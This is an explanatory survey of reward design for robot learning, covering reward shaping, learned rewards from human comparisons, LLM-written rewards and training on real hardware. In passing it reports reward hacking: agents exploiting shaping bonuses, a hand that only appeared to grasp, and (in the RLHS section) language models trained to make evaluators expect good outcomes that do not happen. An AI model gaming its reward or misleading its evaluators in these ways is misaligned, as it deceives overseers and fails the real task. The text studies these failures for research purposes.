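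Klassen's course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a simple example. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forwards. A step forwards now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point every two steps. Without discounting, an agent that does this for long enough earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

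Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that is higher for more promising states. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example without discounting, a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal adds 3 for a step forwards and subtracts 3 for a step back. The agent then loses 2 points by going back and forth, as it did before shaping.

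The general argument is that the sum telescopes. Over $N$ steps, the discounted total of the shaping rewards is:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. In an unending task with $\gamma$ below 1 and a bounded potential, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. That term depends only on the starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount and does not change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping changes the best policy in at least one task.

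In episodic tasks, the potential should be zero in every end state. Otherwise, if the potential counts completed folds, a robot that ruins a nearly finished box would keep the credit for those folds when the attempt ends. For a continuing task judged by average reward, the shaping term should use $\gamma = 1$. Its total is then $\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$, which becomes negligible when divided by a large enough number of steps.

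### What potential-based shaping does not fix

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. Adding a shaping term to the points in the boat-racing game would leave circling the lagoon as attractive as before.

The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, which training may never reach. Wiewiora (2011) proved that for algorithms that learn a value for each action, such as Q-learning, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting from different initial values. How much it helps therefore depends on how good the potential is. As Klassen notes, the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, but a designer who already had that function would have little need to train the agent.

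Jeon and colleagues tested shaping on their running humanoid. They added terms for an upright posture, body height and well-aligned legs, either as a direct reward at every step or in potential-based form, and trained ten agents each way. Potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly, but its results varied about half as much between runs, and its weights were much easier to tune. Agents given the direct rewards ended up slightly worse on the basic reward than agents with no shaping, apparently because they favored posture over running.

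The agents trained without shaping ran with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. In theory, potential-based shaping cannot change which gait is best, so the unshaped agents had probably settled on a worse one. Jeon and colleagues suggest that turned-in legs help a robot avoid falling sideways early in training, and that the gait then persists.

They also had to leave the discount factor out of the shaping term, because including it made training unstable. This strictly breaks the guarantee, but the effect is small. With $\gamma = 0.99$ in the return and 1 in the shaping term, the discounted total is the same as if the shaping term had included the discount factor, except for an extra reward of 1% of the potential at each step.

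### What experts do when they write a reward

Most designers work by trial and error: they write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then tested what can go wrong, using a small game in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A designer sets the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

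Booth and colleagues first trained agents on 5,196 such rewards using Q-learning. They ranked the rewards by the agents' scores, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rankings had almost nothing in common, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect on a smaller set of 107 rewards. In the most extreme case, the same reward led to a total score of 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. That gap was partly luck, but the averages over 30 new runs still differed ninefold, at about 139,000 and 15,000. A reward can therefore be overfitted, meaning it works well with the algorithm its designer happened to use and badly with others.

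The researchers also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students at four US universities, to train the best agent they could in an hour. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and could win a $10 bonus for a top-ten result. All but one shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards led to the right behaviour under an optimal policy, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

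Participants usually made the mistake of rating how good each situation is and forgetting that rewards add up. One participant reasoned that being thirsty is worse than being hungry and set the reward for "hungry but not thirsty" at 0.3. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because an agent that walks to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and loses 1 point for each step it is thirsty. About 83% of participants rated situations like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

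Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess (15 of 22) overfitted their reward, meaning they had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice on at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure is harder to interpret because participants knew that the researchers would test their reward only with the algorithm they had chosen, so they had no reason to make it work with others. The invalid rewards are more worrying, since the game has only four numbers to set. The study covered only this game, and real robot tasks may cause different mistakes.

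### Crash rates in published driving rewards

Published rewards for self-driving cars have similar faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for flaws in a reward, most of which need no trained agent, and applied them to 19 research papers. At least 13 of the papers used shaping, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane. In one paper, the reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail came with a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping.

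A simple way to check a reward written by hand is to see whether it ranks two drives correctly when one is obviously better. People find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to score each one, which is also why researchers learn rewards from human comparisons. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate the total reward for both drives under nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total.

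A further check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed and $G$ is the total reward for a trip, this happens when:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a reward gives a car 1 point per kilometre driven, subtracts 10 for a crash and gives nothing for staying parked. On a 10-kilometre trip, the car earns 10 points if it succeeds and 5 − 10 = −5 if it crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when one trip in three succeeds, which means an average of one crash every 10 kilometres. This break-even distance in kilometres equals the crash penalty in points, so a designer who wants at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes would need a penalty of 100,000 points.

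All nine rewards had a shorter break-even distance than the estimated distance between crashes for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. Even under the most cautious reward, an agent that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager would score as well as a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety is the wrong standard. The others were research rewards, so the result does not show how any car on the road drives. But Knox and colleagues showed by calculation, without training an agent, that a policy that scored well on them could be dangerous. For nine of the ten papers they studied most closely, they had to ask the researchers for missing details of the reward or the task settings.

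One defence of small crash penalties is that a large one can teach an inexperienced agent not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but object to changing the true reward to suit the agent's current skill. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, much as *Hold My Beer* does with its penalties for rough movement.

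### Rewards written by language models

Trial and error is slow for people, and a language model can do much of it. Lee and colleagues describe the basic loop, which a system called Eureka established in 2023. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several candidate reward functions as code. The system trains an agent on each one in simulation, keeps the best candidates, and gives the model statistics on each reward term. The model then revises the code. On standard walking and manipulation tasks, the resulting rewards matched or beat those written by experts.

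Eureka's language model receives only numbers, so it can miss bad behaviour that still counts as success. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a humanoid had to walk to a package and push it gently to a target, but under Eureka's reward the robot threw the package there.

Lee and colleagues' own system, the Reward Design Agent, adds a model that can interpret video. It splits the instruction into subtasks, analyzes recordings of the trained robot, scores each subtask and describes what went wrong. In the package task, an early version of the robot leaned on the box with its torso. The system detected that the hands were barely touching the box and changed the code so that forward motion earned reward only while both hands touched it. The robot already moved the package to its target every time, but its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over further rounds.

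On the tabletop tasks, the new system succeeded 90% of the time, against 87% for Eureka. The main difference was in following instructions on four humanoid tasks, where the new system scored 0.70 and Eureka scored 0.47. The new system's success rate on those tasks was only 42%, slightly below Eureka's. The rewards that came with the humanoid benchmark led to 8% success.

The instruction scores probably overstate how well the new system follows instructions. GPT-4.1, a language model, assigned them from videos, and the system improves its rewards using similar judgements from GPT-5, a later model from the same company. Lee and colleagues also wrote the humanoid instructions, so the benchmark's designers could not have designed their rewards around them. The system also needs a lot of computation, since it trains 40 policies for each humanoid task. All the training used SAC, so these rewards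 may be overfitted in the way Booth and colleagues describe.

*ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, writes a new reward whenever someone watches the robot and asks for a change, such as "Way too fast." Across 116 requests in simulation, its policies succeeded 87% of the time on average, and people were satisfied with 86% of the results. It did better than Eureka overall, although the comparison allowed Eureka only one round and Eureka was built for several. A version of ROSETTA that skipped interpreting the request often had a higher success rate, because it tended to leave the old reward almost unchanged and the robot succeeded at something the person had not asked for.

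Rewards for different subtasks can also conflict. In a basketball task, Lee and colleagues found that rewarding the robot for catching the ball discouraged it from trying to throw. They suggest giving the policy the current subtask as an input. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses separate rewards for choosing subtasks and for carrying them out. The reward for choosing can depend on the previous subtask, so it can express a rule such as "pick up a different kind of object from last time". A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express this rule unless the state records the previous object.

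Qian and colleagues had a language model write both kinds of reward for three simulated tasks. Among the agents that completed the task, the share that also followed the extra instructions perfectly was:

| Task | Ordinary reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | 12.5% | 69% |
| Moving food to a sink | 0% | 62.5% |
| Chopping salad in a set order | 10% | 93% |

The first two comparisons are somewhat unfair, because the ordinary reward had no access to the previous subtask. In the salad task, the ordinary reward had all the information it needed, but the language model wrote a correct version only once, probably because it had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping. Thirty people who rated videos of the rescue and salad tasks also preferred the agents with separate rewards. However, the method depends on people supplying a suitable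 list of subtasks in advance, and Qian and colleagues have not yet tried it on a physical robot.

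## Rewards learned from human comparisons

A designer who writes a reward by hand has to decide how heavily to weigh smooth movement against speed. Someone who can't set that weight can often still watch two clips of a robot and say which is better. Preference learning, the most common form of RLHF, builds a reward from many of these comparisons.

### From answers to a reward

The procedure is a loop:

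1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the system cuts short clips from the recordings.
2. A person watches two clips of equal length and picks the better one or calls it a tie.
3. The system fits a reward model to all the answers so far.
4. A standard algorithm such as PPO trains the policy on the reward model's predictions.
5. The new policy produces new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

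The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the total rewards that the reward model assigns to the two clips. The probability that a person prefers the first is then:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

If the clips have returns of 3 and 2, the difference is 1 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. Returns of 103 and 102 also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference. A difference of 3 gives a probability of 95%.

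Training adjusts the reward model to make people's answers as probable as possible under the model. The penalty for each answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives a 73% probability that a person will pick the first clip, the penalty is 0.31 if they pick it and 1.31 if they pick the second. A model that always predicts 50% has a penalty of 0.69 per answer.

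The formula estimates the gap in reward between two clips from how consistently people choose one over the other. If they choose one clip 73% of the time, the estimated gap is 1. If they always choose it, their answers show which clip is better but not by how much. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the right decision depends on the size of the gap. An agent can decline a bet and get 0, or accept it and have an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. Accepting is worth 0.5 on average, but −0.5 if the prize is 9 instead of 11. Someone who compares the outcomes without error ranks winning above declining and declining above losing in both cases, so their answers cannot show whether the agent should bet.

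Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) established the method for deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared clips lasting one or two seconds and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The researchers trained several reward models in parallel and asked people about clips on which the models disagreed. They also assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the 73% above to 71%.

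The same project produced the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Fitting the reward model more closely to people's answers would not have helped, because people could not judge depth from the clips. Collecting new comparisons in each round helps with a different problem. A policy trained for a long time on a fixed reward model tends to find behaviour that the model scores too highly.

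### What a short clip leaves out

The standard version of the method assumes that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. The box-packing robot gets −1 per step until it finishes, so any two clips of equal length from the middle of a job have the same partial return. People who judged this way would have no preference between a neat fold and a clumsy one.

People probably also consider where a clip leads. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another of a car that escapes a likely crash with a scrape. They propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how much worse the behaviour was than the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_L$ is:

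$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t + V^*(s_L)\Big)$$

$V^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. Suppose a crash costs 100 points and a scrape costs 1:

| Clip | Reward inside | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The partial-return model gives the clip of the speeding car a 73% chance of being preferred. The regret model, which replaces higher return with lower regret in the Bradley-Terry formula, gives that clip practically no chance.

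When results depend on luck, Knox and colleagues define regret as the negative sum of the actions' advantages under the best policy. This measures how good the decision was, regardless of its outcome. In the betting example, people who compare by regret prefer both the winning and the losing bet to declining when the prize is 11, and prefer declining to both when it is 9, so their answers now reveal whether to bet. Knox and colleagues proved that if people follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons always identify a reward with the right set of best policies, and that this guarantee does not hold for partial return.

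To find out how people judge clips, the researchers taught participants a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. The reward is +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for most moves. Participants then compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. After the researchers removed people who failed a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep, 50 of the 143 participants remained, with 1,812 answers. The average log loss was 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model, against 0.69 for guessing. The models therefore gave people's answers a typical probability of about 54% and 57% respectively, so the regret model predicted better but left a lot unexplained.

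The difference mattered more when there were few answers. With about 180 answers or more, both models led to near-optimal driving. With between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. The comparison somewhat favored the partial return model, since the researchers had collected some of the answers specifically to help it. Without those answers, that model led to worse driving than random moves.

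However, these participants knew the rewards and had practised the game. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when they watch an unfamiliar robot. The model also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate reward has its own best policy. Knox and colleagues approximated those policies using a set prepared in advance, in a game with only six reward features.

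Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose that people instead add the reward inside the clip to the return they expect if the current policy continues. To do this, people only need to forecast the behaviour they see on the screen. But the sum does not subtract the value of the starting state, so a clip that starts with a nearly finished box scores well even if the robot is clumsy. Knox and colleagues had tested a similar model that used the best policy instead of the current one, and found that regret did at least as well. Assmus and colleagues used only simulated preferences, so their results do not show which model describes people better.

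They do show a trade-off in choosing the length of a clip. If people watch $N$ steps in total, in clips of $L$ steps, the error in estimating how good a policy is has this bound, with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Here $\nu$ is the largest error in people's forecasts of what happens after a clip. Longer clips mean fewer comparisons, which raises the first term. Shorter clips depend more on the forecast. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a five-step clip keeps 96% of the forecast error and a 50-step clip keeps 61%. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best clip length increased with the number of steps the evaluator could watch.

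The method in *SP3O* updates the policy directly, without a reward model. It collects many votes on each pair of clips and converts the share of votes into a difference in return (a 73% share becomes a difference of 1). The experiments used 50 simulated votes per pair. On a 1,000-step task with 50-step clips, 100 updates would take 4.5 million votes, compared with 900 answers for the backflip. Assmus and colleagues accept that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to get.

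### Offsets, advantages and discounting

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the return of an $L$-step clip by $cL$. If two clips have the same length, the difference between their returns stays the same, and so do the predicted answers. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't determine the constant, and the reward model ends up with an arbitrary one.

In a continuing task, such an offset leaves the best policy unchanged, and reward centering removes the trouble it causes for learning. In an episodic task, the agent can change how many times it collects the constant by ending the episode sooner or later. Suppose the van in the delivery game is ten moves from its destination and two moves from a sheep, on roads that cost 1 per move:

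| Constant added | Reach destination | Hit the sheep | Keep driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | −51 | −1 per move |
| +2 | 61 | −47 | +1 per move |
| −20 | −159 | −91 | −21 per move |

With a constant of +2 and no discounting, the best policy is to drive around forever, while with −20 it is to end the episode as quickly as possible by hitting the sheep. Knox and colleagues found that the partial-return model performed catastrophically in such games unless they corrected for the offset. Many researchers avoid the problem by making all episodes equally long. Another solution is to extend clips past the end of an episode, where the reward is zero by definition, so that the comparisons provide information about the constant.

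The offset also matters when the learned "reward" is really an advantage. Suppose people answer according to regret but the system assumes partial return. Since regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed, the function that best explains their answers is the advantage under the best policy, plus an arbitrary constant. When actions have predictable results, that advantage is:

$$A^*(s,a) = r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

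This advantage function is the true reward plus potential-based shaping with the ideal potential, so training on it preserves the best policy as long as its constant offset is right. For the box-packing robot, a step that makes progress has an advantage of 0, and a step that undoes progress has an advantage of −2, because it wastes one step and needs another to repair it. If the learned function is 1.5 too high, these advantages become 1.5 and −0.5. The robot then earns 1 point every time it makes a fold and undoes it, so it has no reason to finish.

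A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), concludes that treating a learned advantage as a reward does little harm once the offset is fixed. This may explain why the partial-return model often works even though it describes people poorly. But it is simpler to choose the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, which requires no further reinforcement learning. An advantage also depends on how the environment behaves, so one learned on dry cardboard could mislead a robot that handles damp cardboard, even if a good box is still worth the same.

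Under the partial-return model, comparisons of single steps do not reveal the discount factor. Longer clips contain some information about it, but people do not generally discount by a fixed factor per step. Many would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. No single discount factor produces both choices. Knox and colleagues suspect that inferring the reward works best with the same discounting that people used when they answered, but nobody can observe that discounting directly. They called their advice speculative because the field had no rigorous account of discounting in preference learning. The 2026 model of Assmus and colleagues still assumes that people discount exponentially at the same rate as the agent.

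### Foreseen and actual consequences

If people judge a clip by what they expect to happen afterwards, an agent can learn to influence their expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *RLHS*, using language models that advise people on products, restaurants and courses. In ordinary RLHF, evaluators judge the advice immediately, so training can favour advice that makes a customer expect a good outcome even if the outcome is bad. RLHS instead simulates what happens next, for example that the customer buys the product and finds a feature missing, and shows this to the evaluator before asking for a judgement. In a study with real users, models trained on this hindsight feedback were better at helping people reach their goals than models trained with ordinary RLHF.

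Hindsight could plausibly help people judge robots too. If the clips of the simulated hand had continued until it tried to lift the object, people would have seen that it was not holding anything. Hindsight can mislead people about investments, because someone who sees only one outcome may reward a bad bet that happened to win. Showing a range of simulated outcomes would reduce the influence of luck, but only if the simulator's probabilities are roughly right.

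### Several judgements instead of one

A single answer can also combine several judgements. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm moved toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast, so it is unclear which attempt is better overall. People therefore compared videos of whole attempts on separate qualities, such as speed and hygiene. In the toast task, they named the qualities themselves and made 1,477 judgements under 41 labels from 295 pairs of videos.

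A single reward model scores all the qualities, taking a video and the name of a quality as input. The researchers apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each quality separately. The policy then learns to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores included in the policy's instructions. After this training, the researchers get good behaviour by requesting high scores.

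They tested each method in 20 trials per task on a real robot arm. The success rates were:

| Method | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into a bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Also imitating successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, same number of video pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
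| One overall preference, more video pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Separate preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The researchers collected about as many answers for the fourth method as separate preferences provided, except for the shorts, where that would have taken too long. The gain therefore does not seem to come simply from having more answers. Separate answers also took a little over half as long each, since people could give several after watching one pair of videos.

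The cube task favours the new method because the task requires a particular one of three bowls, and a single overall score cannot specify which one. Without that task, separate preferences still average 73%, compared with 39% for the fourth method. There is less evidence for choosing the qualities freely than for using several, because the researchers fixed the qualities in advance for every task except the toast.

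How the policy uses the scores also matters. In a simulated task of putting two objects into containers, separate preferences led to 84% success and overall preferences to 79%, a difference within the margin of error. When Torne and colleagues averaged the separate scores into one number and used a different training method, success fell to 18%. Keeping the scores separate also let the policy combine behaviours. In another simulated task, the robot in the demonstrations placed a nut quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right one. When asked for both speed and the right peg, the policy took 253 steps, while the policies trained on overall preferences took more than 390.

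### Reasons for a preference

A reward model can also predict preferences correctly for the wrong reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used simulated tasks in which a robot should handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour within each task. A reward model could therefore predict every preference from colour alone, and would then reward handling the wrong cube when the colours changed.

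Their remedy is to add a short reason to the preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the reward model turns the clip into a vector $\phi$. The method then separates out the part of the clip's vector that points in the direction of the reason:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi \qquad\qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

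In the stricter of two versions, training requires the reward from $\phi_{\parallel}$ to explain the preference and pushes the reward from $\phi_{\perp}$ to be equal for both clips. Colour can then contribute to the preference only if it resembles size along the direction of the reason.

The researchers swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still ranked the clips correctly. For picking up the cube, the results were:

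| Training | Numerical data, two tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 60% | 17% | 53% |
| Reasons as an extra training signal | 62% | 29% | 81% |
| Reasons used to split the reward | 82% | 71% | 96% |

A score of 17% is far below chance, which suggests that the reward model was relying on colour. The larger cube's colour varied across the four tasks, which helped even without reasons. The split did not always score higher; with numerical data, it scored 86% on pulling the cube, against 91% without reasons. It still reached 78% on picking when only a quarter of the preferences came with a reason.

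All the preferences and reasons were synthetic, and in the cube tasks every reason correctly identified size, whereas people's reasons can be vague or mistaken. Training on 16 different wordings of the reason raised the result from 82% to 87%, but every wording still gave the right cause. Hwang and colleagues also tried a more varied set of reasons on another group of simulated tasks, where accuracy on a task not seen in training rose from 55% to 66%.

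### Asking about what the teacher neglected

Christiano and colleagues' system requested human comparisons where its reward models disagreed. This works less well if early teaching has made the system confident about something false. For example, someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but give little thought to its distance from people. The robot may then wrongly infer that distance from people does not matter.

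In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the system keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It uses an earlier method to detect from the demonstrations which features the teacher neglected. It then keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. Next, it asks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the questions focus on them.

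In simulation, this led to 13.0% more reward than standard active questioning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a case with two neglected features.

The system can also tell people which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 participants, the corrected starting beliefs and these explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. The explanations also reduced the participants' reported workload. But the researchers gave the system the correct list of neglected features, so they did not test what happens when it fails to detect them.

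Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but results got worse as the questions continued. The answers showed how people felt about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. Some participants disliked the restriction for the same reason. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not yet tested this.

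### Corrections as comparisons

People also express preferences when they stop a robot and correct it. A robot can learn by copying these corrections, but they are often quick rescues rather than examples of ideal behaviour. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) treats a correction as evidence only that the new movement was better than the one the robot had planned. Its data are 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a real robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

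Each correction produces two kinds of comparison. The first compares the planned and corrected movements at 30 matching points and treats the corrected movement as better at each. The second compares moments leading up to the person's intervention. The method assumes that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse, so it treats each moment as better than the next. A network then learns from these pairs to score the robot's behaviour, much as a reward model does.

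In the runs used to choose the settings, comparisons based on the correction were better than those based on timing for inferring where the person wanted the object. Their errors were 0.07 and 0.16 respectively, measured by KL divergence, which is how far the predicted probabilities are from the target. Treating each correction as a single comparison between whole movements gave an error of 0.70. Comparisons based on timing were better for predicting when a person would intervene, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18.

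A steady decline is a crude assumption, since a robot may do well until it suddenly slips. Wang and Fitzgerald also tried assuming that behaviour improves up to some point and then declines, but this gave worse results on both tests, possibly because the method has to guess where the peak was. Using both kinds of comparison worked well on both tests, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned scores to control a robot, so it is unknown whether the scores would reduce how often people need to correct it.

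## Training robots on real hardware with outcome labels and corrections

An operator's correction concerns one moment of a task, while the robot's owner cares whether the whole job gets done. For the box-packing robot, Physical Intelligence used RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), which combines corrections with a success or failure label for each attempt. The company released it in November 2025, and Amin and colleagues presented it at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026.

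RECAP starts from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Such models first learn by imitating people who operate the robot remotely. Imitation alone rarely makes a robot reliable, because if the gripper lands slightly off target, the scene no longer looks like the demonstrations and the next error is likely to be larger. The robot needs practice in the situations its own mistakes create, but if it imitated everything it did in practice, it would learn to repeat those mistakes.

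### The training loop

RECAP separates good actions from bad ones in a loop:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. In some attempts an expert watches and takes over when something goes wrong. People label every attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A value function learns from all the recordings so far to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The system marks each action as positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold.
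4. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with the mark added to its written instruction. When the robot works, the instruction always asks for positive actions.

The reward is the one from the earlier box-packing example: −1 per step, 0 on success and a large penalty, $-C$, on failure.

The critic matters most when a mistake causes failure only later. Amin and colleagues give the example of a robot that grips the handle of an espresso machine's filter at a bad angle and then cannot insert it. A critic trained on many such attempts lowers its estimate as soon as the robot grips the handle, so the grip gets the negative mark even though the attempt fails during insertion. The system measures each advantage over 50 steps, or one second.

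Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own practice counts as positive, rather than setting it at zero. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they counted only 10% as positive because imitation had already produced a reliable but slow policy.

A small example shows why the marks improve the policy. Suppose the robot folds a flap quickly 30% of the time and slowly 70% of the time, and that 80% of the quick folds but only 20% of the slow ones get a positive mark. Among positive actions, the share of quick folds is then:

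$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 63\%$$

Asking for positive actions therefore roughly doubles the share of quick folds. The designer can also exaggerate the difference between the policy with and without the mark. Doubling its strength in this example would raise the share to 87%. Amin and colleagues found that high settings of this strength can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so they rely mainly on the threshold.

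### What the failure penalty decides

The constant $C$ sets how much time the robot should spend to avoid a failure. Suppose a fast policy takes 100 steps and fails 10% of the time, while a careful one takes 200 steps and fails 2% of the time. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the expected returns are:

$$\text{fast: } -100 - 0.10\,C \qquad\qquad \text{careful: } -200 - 0.02\,C$$

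The careful policy is better only when $0.08\,C$ exceeds 100, that is, when $C$ exceeds 1,250. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, this means counting a failure as worse than losing 25 seconds.

The break-even point also depends on how attempts fail. If every failed attempt runs to a 600-step limit, the fast policy averages 150 steps and the careful one 208. The careful policy is then better once $C$ exceeds 725, because failures already take up extra time.

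Amin and colleagues describe $C$ as a large constant that ensures low values for failed attempts. However, a very large penalty could hide a real gain in speed. With $C$ at 100,000, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the critic's estimate of the failure risk changes the value by 100 steps. *DistAL* (2026) makes a related criticism, calling credit assignment through the failure penalty "noisy and indirect". It instead scores each camera image by its similarity to the model's original training data. This improved results on a range of simulated and real tasks, most of all where success and failure look different. But a good new technique may also look unfamiliar and so get a low score.

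### Results on laundry, boxes and coffee

Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour, and compared the final policies with the same model before it practised:

| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 attempts in each of two rounds, no corrections | Up 50% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections | More than doubled |
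| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | More than doubled |
| Boxes | 600 s | 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Doubled |

Failure rates on the varied laundry and espresso tasks roughly halved. Final success rates were around 90% or higher on every task except the varied laundry. In most of the remaining box failures, the robot ran out of time. Box throughput fell after the first round of practice and rose in the second, so a short trial could have been misleading.

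The researchers also trained policies on the same T-shirt data with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates actions with higher advantages more strongly. Both had far lower throughput than RECAP. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but worked slowly. PPO, which normally learns from fresh data, needed a tight limit on its updates to stay stable and performed poorly. AWR and PPO started from the ordinary pretrained model, which weakens the comparison, because RECAP's model had already learned to use advantage marks during pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

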